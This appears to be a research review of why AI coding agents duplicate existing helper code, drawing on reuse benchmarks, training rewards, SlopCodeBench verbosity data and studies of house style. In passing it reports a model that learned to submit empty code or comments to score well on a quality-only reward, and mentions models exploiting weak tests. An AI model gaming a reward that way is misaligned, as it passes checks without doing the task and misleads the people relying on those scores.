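The model affected reuse more than the harness did. Moving a model from one harness to the other changed how often it reused its own functions by about 4 percentage points at most, while within OpenCode the rate ranged from 67.0% for GPT‑5.6 Terra to 86.4% for DeepSeek-v4.1-flash. Separate tools for reading and searching made little difference, so the cause is more likely to be the models themselves, perhaps how their developers trained them.

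RepoReuse didn't include the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Sol as the flagship of the series. A stronger model might recognise more often that an existing function fits the task. It would also write fewer faulty functions, so it would have less reason to avoid reusing its earlier code in later sessions.

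*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller benchmark, pairs each of its small C++ projects with ordinary tests and a check on the structure of the solution. It tested several leading models of early 2026, including GPT‑5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though these weren't necessarily stronger than Terra. Three of the tasks were about reuse. Of the 23 configurations, which included some models without an agent harness, 22 passed one of these tasks and none passed either of the other two.

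In one task that none of the models passed, the project already had code to validate search filters, and the model had to add support for filters typed on a single line, such as `status=open, priority=3`. The intended solution splits the text and passes the pieces to the existing validation code. The check looks for signs that the model wrote its own validation instead, such as a call to the standard C++ function for converting text to a number.

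Zhu and colleagues suggest that models do well when the project makes the right approach obvious and struggle when they have to work it out. That fits the results, but three tasks are very few. A configuration also had to pass the ordinary tests, so some of these failures may have had nothing to do with reuse. When all 23 configurations fail a task, the result can't show whether the stronger models came closer.

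## Has training taught models to prefer self-contained code?

Agents in RepoReuse read nearly all of their own earlier functions but didn't call about a quarter of them. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the agents' "disposition" but don't test where it comes from. It may come from training that taught models to prefer self-contained code, meaning code that doesn't depend on the rest of the project. A model with that preference would tend to write its own phone function even with a suitable helper in its context, no reason to doubt the helper, and nothing in the task discouraging its use.

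In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text and code. In post-training, developers adjust it with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Either stage could teach the model to prefer self-contained code. Researchers have found evidence for some of the steps by which this could happen, but apparently nobody has directly tested whether a particular stage makes a model less likely to reuse code.

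### Standalone functions in benchmarks and training data

For several years, developers measured code models largely with HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks from 2021. In each of HumanEval's 164 hand-written problems, the model gets a function's name, arguments and description and writes the code, which is then tested. *FastCoder* (2025) notes that both benchmarks focus on standalone functions, which use only built-in functions and standard libraries. A typical answer would be a function like `clean_phone_number`.

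Code in real projects contains many calls to other project functions, whereas HumanEval contains none. *CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analysed the most popular Java and Python projects on GitHub and found that more than 70% of their functions were not standalone. *In Line with Context* (2026) gives a figure that seems to conflict with this: 62% of the functions in DevEval, a benchmark drawn from real Python projects, had no caller or callee in their repository. Both figures could be right, because *CoderEval* also counted functions as not standalone if they depend on an outside library, or on a type or constant defined elsewhere.

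A benchmark can affect training indirectly if developers choose data that raises the score. In one well-documented case, *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite millions of Python files from GitHub. The first rewrite improved the files' style. The second made them self-contained by "resolving dependencies", made their algorithms more efficient, and turned trivial snippets into instructive examples. If the original file imported `normalize_phone` from elsewhere in its project, a self-contained version would need its own code for cleaning phone numbers.

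Fujii and colleagues then continued pre-training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture that included this data. It scored 17 points higher on HumanEval than the same model trained on Stack-Edu, which contains filtered but unrewritten code. The second rewrite accounted for 5 to 6 of those points. The developers of an open model later used the same prompts to build their own version of the dataset. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the original had raised coding scores more than any other ready-made synthetic code dataset they considered.

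At least two groups trained models on code that had lost its links to other files, partly because of benchmark scores. Neither reports how this affected code reuse. The gain of 5 to 6 points can't be credited to self-containment alone, because the same rewrite changed the algorithms. Olmo 3 had already learned from ordinary GitHub files in pre-training, with their imports and calls intact. Some of the data that developers add later consists mostly of standalone functions, but training text as a whole does not. Fujii and colleagues point out that the makers of leading open-weight models don't publish their pre-training data, so outsiders can't check how common such rewriting is.

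### The same reward for a call and a copy

Reinforcement learning for coding agents usually relies on tests. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), passing a test suite is widely regarded as the most reliable reward for tasks like fixing GitHub issues. *Li²SAO* (2026) uses a typical version, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 if its change makes the issue's failing tests pass without breaking any test that passed before, and 0 otherwise.

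If the signup form were a training task, and its tests used only ordinary American numbers, the rewards would be:

| Agent's solution | New tests | Existing tests | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports and calls `normalize_phone` | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| Writes `clean_phone_number` | Pass | Pass | 1 |

People sometimes treat this tie as an explanation for duplication, but a tie doesn't teach a model to prefer either solution. Suppose an agent reuses the helper in a share $q$ of its attempts. Attempts that reuse it pass with probability $p_{\text{call}}$, and the others pass with probability $p_{\text{copy}}$. The average reward is

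$$R = q\,p_{\text{call}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{copy}}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dq} = p_{\text{call}} - p_{\text{copy}}$$

Training pushes the agent towards reusing code or rewriting it, depending on which passes the tests more often. If both pass equally often, the reward favors neither, and any habit from pre-training can survive. Training would create a preference for rewriting only if solutions that call existing code failed more often, perhaps because the agent misreads what a helper returns. The tests could also favor reuse. For example, whoever wrote `clean_phone_number` didn't know the convention that the existing helper follows, so the function would get a reward of 0 if a single test used a phone number with an extension.

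It isn't known which case is more common in training. RepoReuse reports a link between reuse and passing tests, but this doesn't settle the question because the paper compares different models, not different solutions by the same model.

There is better evidence that a quality can stay poor when the reward doesn't measure it. *RLPF* (2026) compared a model trained only to write correct code with one whose reward also depended on speed. The two were about equally good at writing correct programs, but roughly 85% of the second model's correct programs beat a baseline for speed, compared with about 63% of the first's. Reuse may work the same way, in which case test-based training failed to correct the habit of duplicating code but didn't necessarily cause it.

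Some rewards would score the two solutions in the table differently. *CodeMidas* (2026) lists methods that score a change by its similarity to the developers' actual fix, or against a rubric based on the codebase. If the developers' version calls `normalize_phone`, a solution that reimplements it should score lower. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) proposes scoring the agent's steps as well, and one of its rules subtracts 0.05 if the agent edits a file before searching or reading anything. That rule might help an agent find the helper, but it wouldn't penalize an agent that reads the helper and then writes its own version.

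### Code that looks complete

Many developers also train models on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second rates highly. Huang and colleagues suggest that this leads agents to write code that looks correct and helpful on the surface. They suggest this to explain why reviewers reacted mildly to agents' pull requests, but they don't test it.

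A person who compares two answers in isolation might reasonably prefer the one that duplicates logic. They can read the self-contained `clean_phone_number` from start to finish. The version that calls `normalize_phone` is shorter, but they can't tell what the helper does, or even whether it exists. The longer answer might lose this advantage if they could see the whole repository and run the code.

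The closest evidence concerns length. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code, cites work by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based purely on length reproduced most of the benefits of preference training. Rewriting a helper function usually takes more code than calling an existing one, so a bias towards length could favour duplication. However, Kadam notes that nobody has studied this effect on code quality, and models don't always write long programs. In *ProgramBench* (2026), where models rebuilt existing programs from scratch, their solutions had a median of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals.

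### Suggestions that programmers accept

Completion tools have a more direct measure of approval, because a programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains its completion model on these decisions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts a suggestion with probability $p$, its expected reward is

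$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model should therefore show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. After this training, Cursor's model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Suppose programmers accept a five-line phone function 40% of the time, because they can see what it does, and a call to an unfamiliar helper 30% of the time. The average reward would be 0.15 for the function and 0.05 for the call, so training would favour the function. If programmers knew the helper and accepted the call more often than the function, training would favour the call. Nobody seems to have published acceptance rates for the two kinds of suggestion. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion, which could affect this comparison, but the company doesn't give the formula.

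The reward that Jackson and colleagues describe understandably has no term for how easy the code is to maintain, since the programmer decides within seconds and the problems a duplicate causes may appear months later. According to a summary on daily.dev, Cursor also trains its agent model, Composer, on users' reactions, and after this training the agent's edits survived 2.28% more often. Survival is a slightly better signal for reuse because a developer who notices a duplicate may delete it, though a duplicate that nobody notices still counts as a success.

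None of this can explain duplication by models that never trained on accepted suggestions. The explanation applies only to particular products and needs evidence from them.

### How close have researchers come to a direct test?

The most direct test would give a model the same task and the same visible helper before and after each stage of training. If the base model (the model after pre-training only) already rewrites the helper instead of calling it, pre-training is the likely source. If rewriting becomes more common only after reinforcement learning, the rewards are the more likely source.

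Researchers have compared base models with post-trained ones, but not on whether they prefer self-contained code. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions were usually worse than their base versions at filling a gap in existing code. That might affect how well a model fits new code into a file, but the study measured correctness, not reuse. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) is closer in method because it measured a preference, by comparing the scores that models gave to continuations in different programming languages. Instruction training strengthened the separation between languages in all 15 settings, by 12% on average. A similar study could put a helper function in the context and compare the scores for starting a call to it, such as `normalize_phone(`, and for starting a new function.

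Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for default habits in finished models. In *Precedent or Intent?*, they gave four agents a small web application and asked them to add a feature that could be written in two equally correct ways. In one of six such choices, the agent could return an error on the spot or raise an exception for central code to handle. When the repository had no similar features to imitate, all 60 runs returned the error on the spot. Across the six choices, agents picked the same default in 359 of 360 runs. When every existing feature did the opposite, they followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs.

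These agents share defaults, but nearby code can override them. If reuse works the same way, an agent is most likely to write its own phone function when no nearby form already calls the helper. But Zhu and colleagues describe the defaults as the most direct way to do each task. Calling an existing helper is more direct than writing another, so a preference for direct code could encourage reuse.

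*ProgramBench* found that models wrote only 10% to 29% as many functions as the original programs had. Their functions were also longer, by a factor of 1.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The median solution had 3 files, compared with 15 for the originals. Poor search can't explain these differences, because the models had no existing code to find. The results suggest that models tend not to divide programs into small shared parts, which is related to rewriting a helper but isn't the same thing. Part of the difference may also reflect features that the solutions lacked.

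Training models to use existing code seems to work. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs to Fully Utilize the Cross-file Context in Repository-level Code Completion*, built 132,000 training examples in which the right completion either called a function from another file or resembled code there. Several models became substantially better at completing code in repositories. However, the examples that resembled existing code may have made the models better at duplicating it. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) instead uses a reward based on how many edits separate the model's code from the original, which favours a call wherever the original author made one.

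Even a large improvement from such training wouldn't prove that earlier training caused the problem. A model might fail to use code in other files because it is bad at following long contexts, and the training could fix that too.

Rewards for "maintainability" usually have little to do with reuse. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) based its reward on unit tests and a Python type checker, so `clean_phone_number` could get full marks with the right type annotations. The tests were necessary because, in early experiments that rewarded quality alone, the model learned to submit empty code or comments, which contain no faults. Kadam trained two Gemma models with a similar reward for code that passed its tests and triggered no warnings from code-checking tools. Maintainability warnings fell by about a third compared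 with choosing the best of four attempts by the untrained model, but ratings by another AI model hardly changed. The training improved what was rewarded, which did not include reuse. A penalty for clones would measure reuse, but it has other problems.

Training could easily have affected reuse without researchers noticing. In Kadam's review, which covers work up to October 2026, only 15 of the 124 studies that tried to improve code through training measured a quality, other than correctness, that they weren't trying to improve. Kadam found no study that measured how a bias towards length, or a habit of exploiting weak tests, affects the quality of a model's code.

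### Caution about code the agent hasn't tested

An agent may rewrite a helper even if it has no general preference for self-contained code. If an agent building a form calls an existing helper such as `normalize_phone`, the form depends on code that the agent hasn't tested and may not fully understand. The helper might fail on an empty field or return a format that the form can't store. The agent can fully check five new lines of its own, so writing them may be safer if the helper is badly documented.

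RepoReuse may have made this problem worse, because the tests that Ma and colleagues deleted would also have shown that the libraries' functions work. The agents could still run a function to see what it returned, so the missing tests can explain only part of the gap.

Researchers could distinguish caution from a learned preference by giving agents two copies of a repository that differ only in whether the helper has clear, passing tests for the inputs the form needs. Cautious agents should call the tested helper more often, while the tests should make little difference to agents with a general preference for self-contained code. Researchers could also check the logs for whether an agent tried the helper on a few numbers before deciding against it, which a cautious agent has a reason to do.

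### The risk of changing shared code

Sometimes the helper almost fits. Suppose the signup form must accept numbers that start with `00`, which `normalize_phone` doesn't handle yet. The agent can change the helper, but that may also affect billing and customer support. Or it can write a separate function for the form, which can't break the other callers.

Rewards based on tests can make this difference matter. Under the rule in *Li²SAO*, a change that fixes the issue but breaks one old test earns 0, and *WEAVE* (2026) also reduces the reward when tests break. If editing the helper breaks an old test in one attempt out of ten and writing a separate function never does, the separate function earns more on average. Training could therefore teach agents to avoid editing shared code. That habit would also be learned, but it would be narrower, because it gives an agent no reason to write its own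 version of a helper that already fits.

This suggests comparing how often agents duplicate helpers that work as they are and helpers that need a change. If the risk of breaking callers is the cause, agents should mainly duplicate helpers that need a change, especially those with many callers. A general preference for self-contained code should produce duplicates of both kinds. RepoReuse offers a partial answer. Its agents weren't allowed to change existing files, so the risk of breaking callers can't explain why they rewrote functions they could have called unchanged.

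### Instructions to keep the change small

Developers often want an agent to change only what the task requires, and training can teach it to do this. *BitsAI-Fix* (2025) trained a model to fix warnings from code-checking tools and penalized unnecessary edits. The model made redundant changes in 1.72% of its fixes, compared with 12.15% for DeepSeek-R1, which hadn't had this training.

When a helper is ready to import, reusing it usually keeps a change small, since a call takes fewer lines than a new function. When the existing logic is hard to reach, copying it can be the smaller change. If the phone code sits in the middle of a long billing function, reusing it means the agent has to extract it into a helper, update the billing code and call the helper from the form. Pasting or rewriting the logic in `signup/forms.py` leaves the billing code alone, and a reviewer who asked for a small change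 might prefer that.

Researchers could run the same task with an instruction to keep the change small, with no instruction about size, and with explicit permission to reorganise other files. If narrow scope causes the duplication, permission should reduce it where reuse requires extracting or moving code, and make little difference where the agent only needs to add an import. If an agent with this permission still writes its own version of a tested, importable helper, that would be much better evidence of a learned preference.

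## Does duplication build up as agents keep extending a codebase?

Duplicates build up in a codebase if agents add them faster than anyone merges them. In RepoReuse, half of the task chains contained a reimplementation after five tasks, but the rules barred agents from editing existing files, so they couldn't have merged duplicates. In the more realistic case, an agent can reorganise its earlier code and has to keep adding features to it.

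### Agents extending their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems, divided into a total of 196 stages called checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program in an empty directory. At each later one, the agent starts a new session with no memory of the earlier work and receives the existing program and a description of features to add. For example, one problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text, and later checkpoints add support for other programming languages and for searching by code structure.

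The descriptions specify only the program's external behaviour, so the agent decides how to organise the code. It never sees the tests. The basic prompt says the agent only needs to meet the specification completely, which gives it little reason to tidy up the code.

In *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski describes a typical result from an earlier version of the benchmark, in which Claude Opus 4.5 was building a digital circuit simulator. At checkpoint 3 it wrote `parse_literal`, a 65-line function that reads numbers in several notations. When checkpoint 4 introduced a third signal value, X, alongside 0 and 1, the agent wrote a 75-line function, `parse_3val_literal`, with much the same structure and error messages. It added more than 4,500 lines over the following checkpoints but never merged the two functions. It also wrote a second version of the 150-line class that evaluates circuits,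 repeating parts of the original almost word for word.

Poor search probably doesn't explain the duplication here. The whole program was in one file, and the two functions are so similar that the agent had probably read the first before writing the second, although a model can also write nearly the same code twice independently. Orlanski argues that one function with an option to allow X would have saved more than 60 lines. That may be a slight overestimate, because the second function also returns an extra value, but the two could have shared most of their logic.

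### How the verbosity score works

Orlanski and colleagues measure the build-up with a score they call verbosity. It combines clones with code that is merely wordy:

$$\text{verbosity} = \frac{|F \cup C|}{L} = \frac{|F| + |C| - |F \cap C|}{L}$$

Here $L$ is the number of lines of code and $F$ is the set of lines that match any of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as storing a value in a variable that the program uses only once. $C$ is the set of lines that duplicate the structure of other code in the program.

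Suppose a 100-line file has 30 lines that match a wasteful pattern and 15 that are clones, with 5 lines in both groups. Its verbosity is (30 + 15 − 5) / 100 = 0.40. A 100-line file with 40 cloned lines and no wasteful ones would also score 0.40, as would one with 40 wasteful lines and no clones.

Most of the score comes from wordy code rather than clones. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, hosts the *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, which listed the two parts separately in October 2026. For GPT‑5.5, 24.9% of lines matched a wasteful pattern and 4.7% were clones. The combined score was 26.9%, so about 2.7% of lines were both.

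### Clones account for most of the growth

Verbosity rose between the first and last checkpoints in 75.5% of runs. Of its two parts, structural duplication grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. The agents wrote wordy code from the start, but they duplicated more of their own code as they extended it.

A rough calculation supports this reading. Verbosity grew by 1.44 percentage points per checkpoint, and the average problem has 5.4 checkpoints, so the total rise was about 6.4 points. On the leaderboard, clones averaged 9.6% of lines across the paper's 15 models. If the clone share nearly doubled and 9.6% was its midpoint, it rose by about 6.2 points, from 6.5% to 12.7%. Clones alone could explain almost all of the growth in verbosity.

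Some of this growth might have happened even if the agents' habits stayed the same, because new code in a longer program has more existing code to match. But the examples suggest that missed chances to share code also contribute. In a program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. By the end, it handled each of seven command-line options with the same pair of branches, and the agent had never written a helper for them.

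The benchmark doesn't test whether agents reuse other people's helpers. Every program starts from an empty directory, so an agent can duplicate only code it wrote itself, in the current session or an earlier one. A clone count based on structure would probably also miss a function like `clean_phone_number`.

### Human projects also grow more verbose

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues scored 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. The agents' programs had an average verbosity of 0.44, 2.3 times the repositories' average of 0.19.

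Duplication can explain at most about 10 of the 25 percentage points in that gap, because only about 10% of the agents' lines were clones. The rest must come from wordier code. This upper limit assumes that the human repositories contained no clones. The paper doesn't give a separate clone figure for them, so the true contribution of duplication could be much smaller.

The researchers sampled up to 30 commits from each repository's history and found that verbosity had risen in 68% of those with enough data, not far below the agents' 75.5%. But the median rise from one sampled commit to the next was only 0.22 points, about a seventh of the agents' rise per checkpoint.

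These steps aren't equivalent, because a checkpoint adds a substantial set of features to a small, young program, while two sampled commits may be days or years apart in a large one. Totals are easier to compare. Repositories had an average of 29 sampled commits, so a project growing at the median rate would gain about 6 points over its sampled history, about as much as the agents gained in five or six checkpoints. People may also duplicate code quickly in the first weeks of a project, so the fairest comparison would be with human programmers who solved the same problems from an empty directory, but the benchmark doesn't include any.

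The same repositories show little change in ordinary projects. In the 321 that had enough commits before and after January 2024, median verbosity rose by only 0.2 points between the two periods. This fits the small or unclear effects that He et al. and Marchezan et al. found in whole codebases.

### Newer models duplicate less

The paper's newest model was GPT‑5.5. By November 2026, Snorkel AI had added several later ones, some of them at two levels of reasoning effort:

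| Model | Effort | Verbosity | Cloned lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.5 | High | 0.319 | 4.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 0.240 | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 0.347 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 0.240 | 2.2% |
| GPT‑6 Sol | Medium | 0.391 | 2.5% |
| GPT‑6 Sol | Extra high | 0.363 | 20.3% |
| GPT‑6 Astra | Medium | 0.229 | 1.2% |
| GPT‑6 Astra | Extra high | 0.158 | 1.9% |

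GPT‑6 Astra's programs contained far fewer clones than those of any model in the paper, where clone rates ranged from 4.4% to 14.4%. At extra high effort, its verbosity was also below the human average of 0.19. GPT‑5.5 has the same score on the leaderboard as in the paper, so the two seem to use the same scale.

This is good evidence that language models can extend their own code without heavy duplication. But the improvement is uneven. At higher effort, Opus 5.5 produced fewer clones, while GPT‑6 Sol produced eight times as many. Each setting was run only once, so a few highly repetitive programs could have a large effect on the results. The leaderboard also gives only averages over all checkpoints, and a model with few clones on average may still add more at every step. Nobody has published the growth rates for these newer models.

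### What happens when the prompt asks for better code?

Orlanski and colleagues also tested whether instructions help. In their "anti-slop" prompt, they ask for clean, well-organised code and list habits to avoid, such as heavy nesting and unnecessary checks. In a second prompt, "plan-first", they tell the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor. Compared with the basic prompt, these instructions cut initial verbosity by up to 34.8%.

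These are the averages over all checkpoints for the basic prompt and the anti-slop prompt:

| Model | Verbosity | Checkpoints with every test passed | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.3 Codex | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT‑5.4 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT‑5.5 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The two prompts produced better code but raised the cost of a checkpoint by an average of 12.1%. The share of checkpoints where the code passed every test fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt.

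The loss of correctness is less certain than the extra cost. GPT‑5.5 passed 18 checkpoints, down from 29, but the checkpoints aren't independent. Each one repeats the earlier tests, so one early mistake can make all the later checkpoints fail. When only the new tests at each checkpoint are counted, GPT‑5.5's score fell from 28.1% to 24.0%, but GPT‑5.4's rose from 23.5% to 25.5%.

The prompts did little to slow the decline in quality, which continued at about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint on average. Quality improved from start to finish only for GPT‑5.4 with the anti-slop prompt. If a prompt cuts a program's starting verbosity by a third, from 0.30 to 0.20, and verbosity then rises by 0.013 per checkpoint, it returns to 0.30 after about eight checkpoints. The program is still less verbose at that point than it would have been without the prompt.

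Neither prompt mentions duplication, so it would be too pessimistic to conclude that instructions can't stop it. The anti-slop prompt discourages "a ton of helper methods", although writing a helper is the usual way to remove repeated logic. From the second checkpoint onwards, it also tells the agent to focus only on the new features, so an agent that followed it literally would leave `parse_literal` and its near-copy alone.

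Even so, the prompts reduced cloning somewhat. The leaderboard doesn't name the prompts, but its solve rates and costs match those in the paper, which makes it possible to compare the clone figures:

| Model | Basic prompt | Anti-slop | Plan-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.3 Codex | 8.4% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT‑5.4 | 7.4% | 4.7% | 6.6% |

The anti-slop prompt reduced clones by about a quarter for one model and a third for the other, but this was a drop of only 2 or 3 percentage points. Verbosity fell by 15 and 9 points, so the prompt mostly made the code less wordy. The request to refactor in plan-first had a smaller effect on clones.

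This suggests that a general request for clean code is worth including but won't keep a growing program free of duplicates. More specific instructions may do better, as listing the existing functions and encouraging their use did in RepoReuse. A team could also ask an agent, as a separate task after every few features, to find and combine functions that do the same job. This experiment didn't test that, so its effect on the growth rate is unknown.

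### Do agents merge duplicates later?

The fall in moved code that GitClear measured suggests that developers in general now reorganise code less, but it doesn't show what agents do when they refactor. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 14,998 commits that agents had made to open-source Java projects, using a program that recognises 103 kinds of refactoring, such as renaming a variable or moving a class. The program found 51,412 refactorings. In 26.1% of the commits, it found at least one refactoring and the commit message also described the work as restructuring or clean-up.

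The mix of operations in the agents' deliberate refactoring was close to that in human refactoring. Changes that affected only the inside of a function, such as renaming a local variable, made up 27.6% of the agents' operations and 24.4% of the human ones. In both groups, more than half of the operations changed only the outward form of the code, for example by renaming a function that other code calls.

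The stated reasons for refactoring differed much more. A language model classified the main purpose of each commit from its message, the title of its pull request and the operations it contained:

| Main purpose | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 52.5% | 11.7% |
| Readability | 28.1% | 25.7% |
| Reuse | 4.6% | 12.9% |
| Removing duplication | 1.1% | 13.7% |

The 1.1% is about 38 of the 3,461 commits that had a clear refactoring purpose, so agents in this dataset very rarely set out to merge duplicates.

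The gap between agents and people is probably smaller than it looks. Horikawa and colleagues took the human figures from 2014 Microsoft research by Miryung Kim, Thomas Zimmermann and Nachiappan Nagappan, so the projects, the decade and the methods all differ. "Maintainability" was also a catch-all category, and both the model and the human checkers had trouble separating it from others. An agent that merges two functions may well describe the change as improving maintainability. But for agents to match the human figure for duplication, about a quarter of their maintainability commits would have to be misclassified this way, which seems like a lot.

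The operations themselves differ less between agents and people. Extracting code into a new function, a common step in merging duplicates, made up 3.0% of the agents' operations. The human share was at most 3.5%, because extraction wasn't among the three most common human operations of its type and the third had a share of 3.5%. Developers also extract code just to shorten a long function, so these figures don't show how many extractions removed a duplicate.

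The commits also don't record whether the developer asked for the refactoring or the agent decided on it. If developers mainly ask agents to tidy names and simplify functions, agents will have merged few duplicates even if they are good at it. OpenAI's Codex made 89% of the commits, so other agents may behave differently.

### How long do problems from AI-written code last?

Even if agents seldom merge duplicates, people might do it for them. The closest evidence comes from *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, in which Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked other kinds of problems that AI tools had introduced. They collected 302,579 commits that carried an explicit sign of an AI tool, from 6,299 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars each. They ran code-checking tools on each changed file before and after the commit to find new problems, such as unused variables, then checked whether each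 problem was still in the latest version of the repository.

Of the 464,900 problems they tracked, 22.7% were still there. Survival varied little with age:

| Time since the commit | Problems still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

If developers removed problems at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones would remain. The pattern suggests that most problems disappear early, often because someone fixes or rewrites the new code, and that the ones that survive the first few months tend to stay. But the groups contain different problems from different projects, so the table can't show this directly.

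The number of surviving problems climbed from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. Much of that increase reflects wider use of AI, since nearly half of the commits came from the last three months of the data. The commits also removed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), so AI tools do clean up code, at least when the problem is one a checker can detect.

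It is harder to say whether 22.7% is high, because Liu and colleagues had no human-written commits for comparison. They cite earlier research in which code smells in human-written code also lasted a long time. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that the method had classified survival correctly in about 85% of cases. The method also counts a problem as gone if someone deletes or completely rewrites the file, even if nobody noticed the problem.

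The study doesn't report on duplicates, and checking one file at a time wouldn't reveal that `signup/forms.py` repeats logic from `utils/phone.py`. Duplicated helpers probably last longer than the problems the study tracked. In one project, a maintainer removed an unused variable the day after Claude introduced it, in a commit whose message mentioned the checker's error. In another, an undefined variable that could crash the program lasted 42 days. `clean_phone_number` triggers no warning and doesn't crash, so developers have no reason to merge the two functions until they come across both or find a bug that affects only one.

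## Does AI-written code follow a project's house style?

Code that duplicates nothing can still fit badly into a project if it ignores the project's conventions. AI tools ignore some kinds of convention more often than others. They format code much as people on the same project do, and names are becoming more alike across projects. The signs that AI tools depart from a project's conventions are mainly in design, where the evidence is also weakest.

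### Three layers of style

Formatting includes indentation and line length. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) gives the example of Google's adk-python project, which indents by two spaces and limits lines to 80 characters. A linter, a program that checks code against mechanical rules, can find any violation of such conventions, and a formatter can correct it automatically.

Naming and idiom are harder to check. If a project's comparable functions all start with `normalize_`, then `clean_phone_number` is out of place. A linter that requires snake_case would still accept it, so someone would have to write a custom rule to catch the wrong verb.

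Design conventions specify which error type to raise, which logger to use, which module may write to the database, and so on. Many require developers to use existing code, like `save_contact()` in the phone project, so breaking one often means bypassing an existing utility. Others, such as a rule to store amounts of money in whole cents, may involve no shared function.

### Formatting differs little within a repository

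The best comparison of agents with people on the same projects is *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established repositories. It compares agents' commits with human commits made to the same repository between June 2025 and August 2026, using a measure called Cliff's δ. For a randomly chosen agent commit and human commit,

$$\delta = P(\text{agent's value is higher}) - P(\text{human's value is higher})$$

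A δ of 0 means that neither tends to be higher, and a δ of 1 means that the agent's value always is. Horikawa and colleagues treat anything below 0.147 as negligible and anything from there to 0.33 as small. These are the results for the median repository:

| Feature | Claude Code | Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in indentation | 0.115 | 0.045 | 0.032 |
| Share of names in camelCase, like `cleanPhone` | 0.036 | 0.011 | 0.109 |
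| Number of names | 0.241 | 0.119 | 0.100 |
| Number of distinct tokens | 0.264 | 0.101 | 0.087 |
| Words in the commit message | 0.693 | 0.422 | 0.692 |

If there were no ties, a Claude Code commit would have more varied indentation than a human commit 56% of the time, and a longer message 85% of the time. Nine of the study's 13 code-style features had an effect size (δ) below 0.1 for all three agents.

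The larger differences in code mostly reflect the size of the change, because a commit that adds more lines contains more names and tokens. The researchers paired agent and human commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, and tested a classifier that saw only the code changes. It rated the agent's commit as more likely to be the agent's about 53% of the time for Claude Code and 55% for Copilot, where guessing would give 50%.

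These commits had reached the project's main branch, so formatters and reviewers may already have corrected them. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) attributes much of the revision work on agents' pull requests to mismatches with the team's expectations, not to functional errors. Some commits labelled human probably also contain AI-written code, since the label means only that the researchers found no sign of an AI tool. Both the earlier corrections and the mislabelled commits would make agents and people look more alike. The features are also too general to reveal a `clean_` prefix that should have been `normalize_`, or a call to the wrong logger.

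### Names are becoming more alike across projects

Marchezan and colleagues mention that other researchers have linked AI assistance to better adherence to coding standards, citing *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Xu and colleagues examined 22,074 GitHub repositories connected with scientific papers. In the Python code, the share of function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. When Xu and colleagues had language models solve programming problems, the models also used snake_case more than people did.

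Snake_case is the usual convention for Python functions, so a rise in its share is some evidence that code is following the language-wide standard more closely. It isn't evidence about house style, because a new snake_case function in a Python project that uses camelCase throughout would raise the overall share while breaking the project's own convention. Xu and colleagues note that some of the naming trends began before language models were in wide use.

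A broader study, *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026), covers six languages. For repositories created in September 2025, it compares those whose commit messages mention an AI tool such as Claude or Copilot with those where a search found no such mention:

| Function names | AI tool mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Python: snake_case | 80.2% | 73.2% |
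| Python: average length | 16.0 characters | 13.7 characters |
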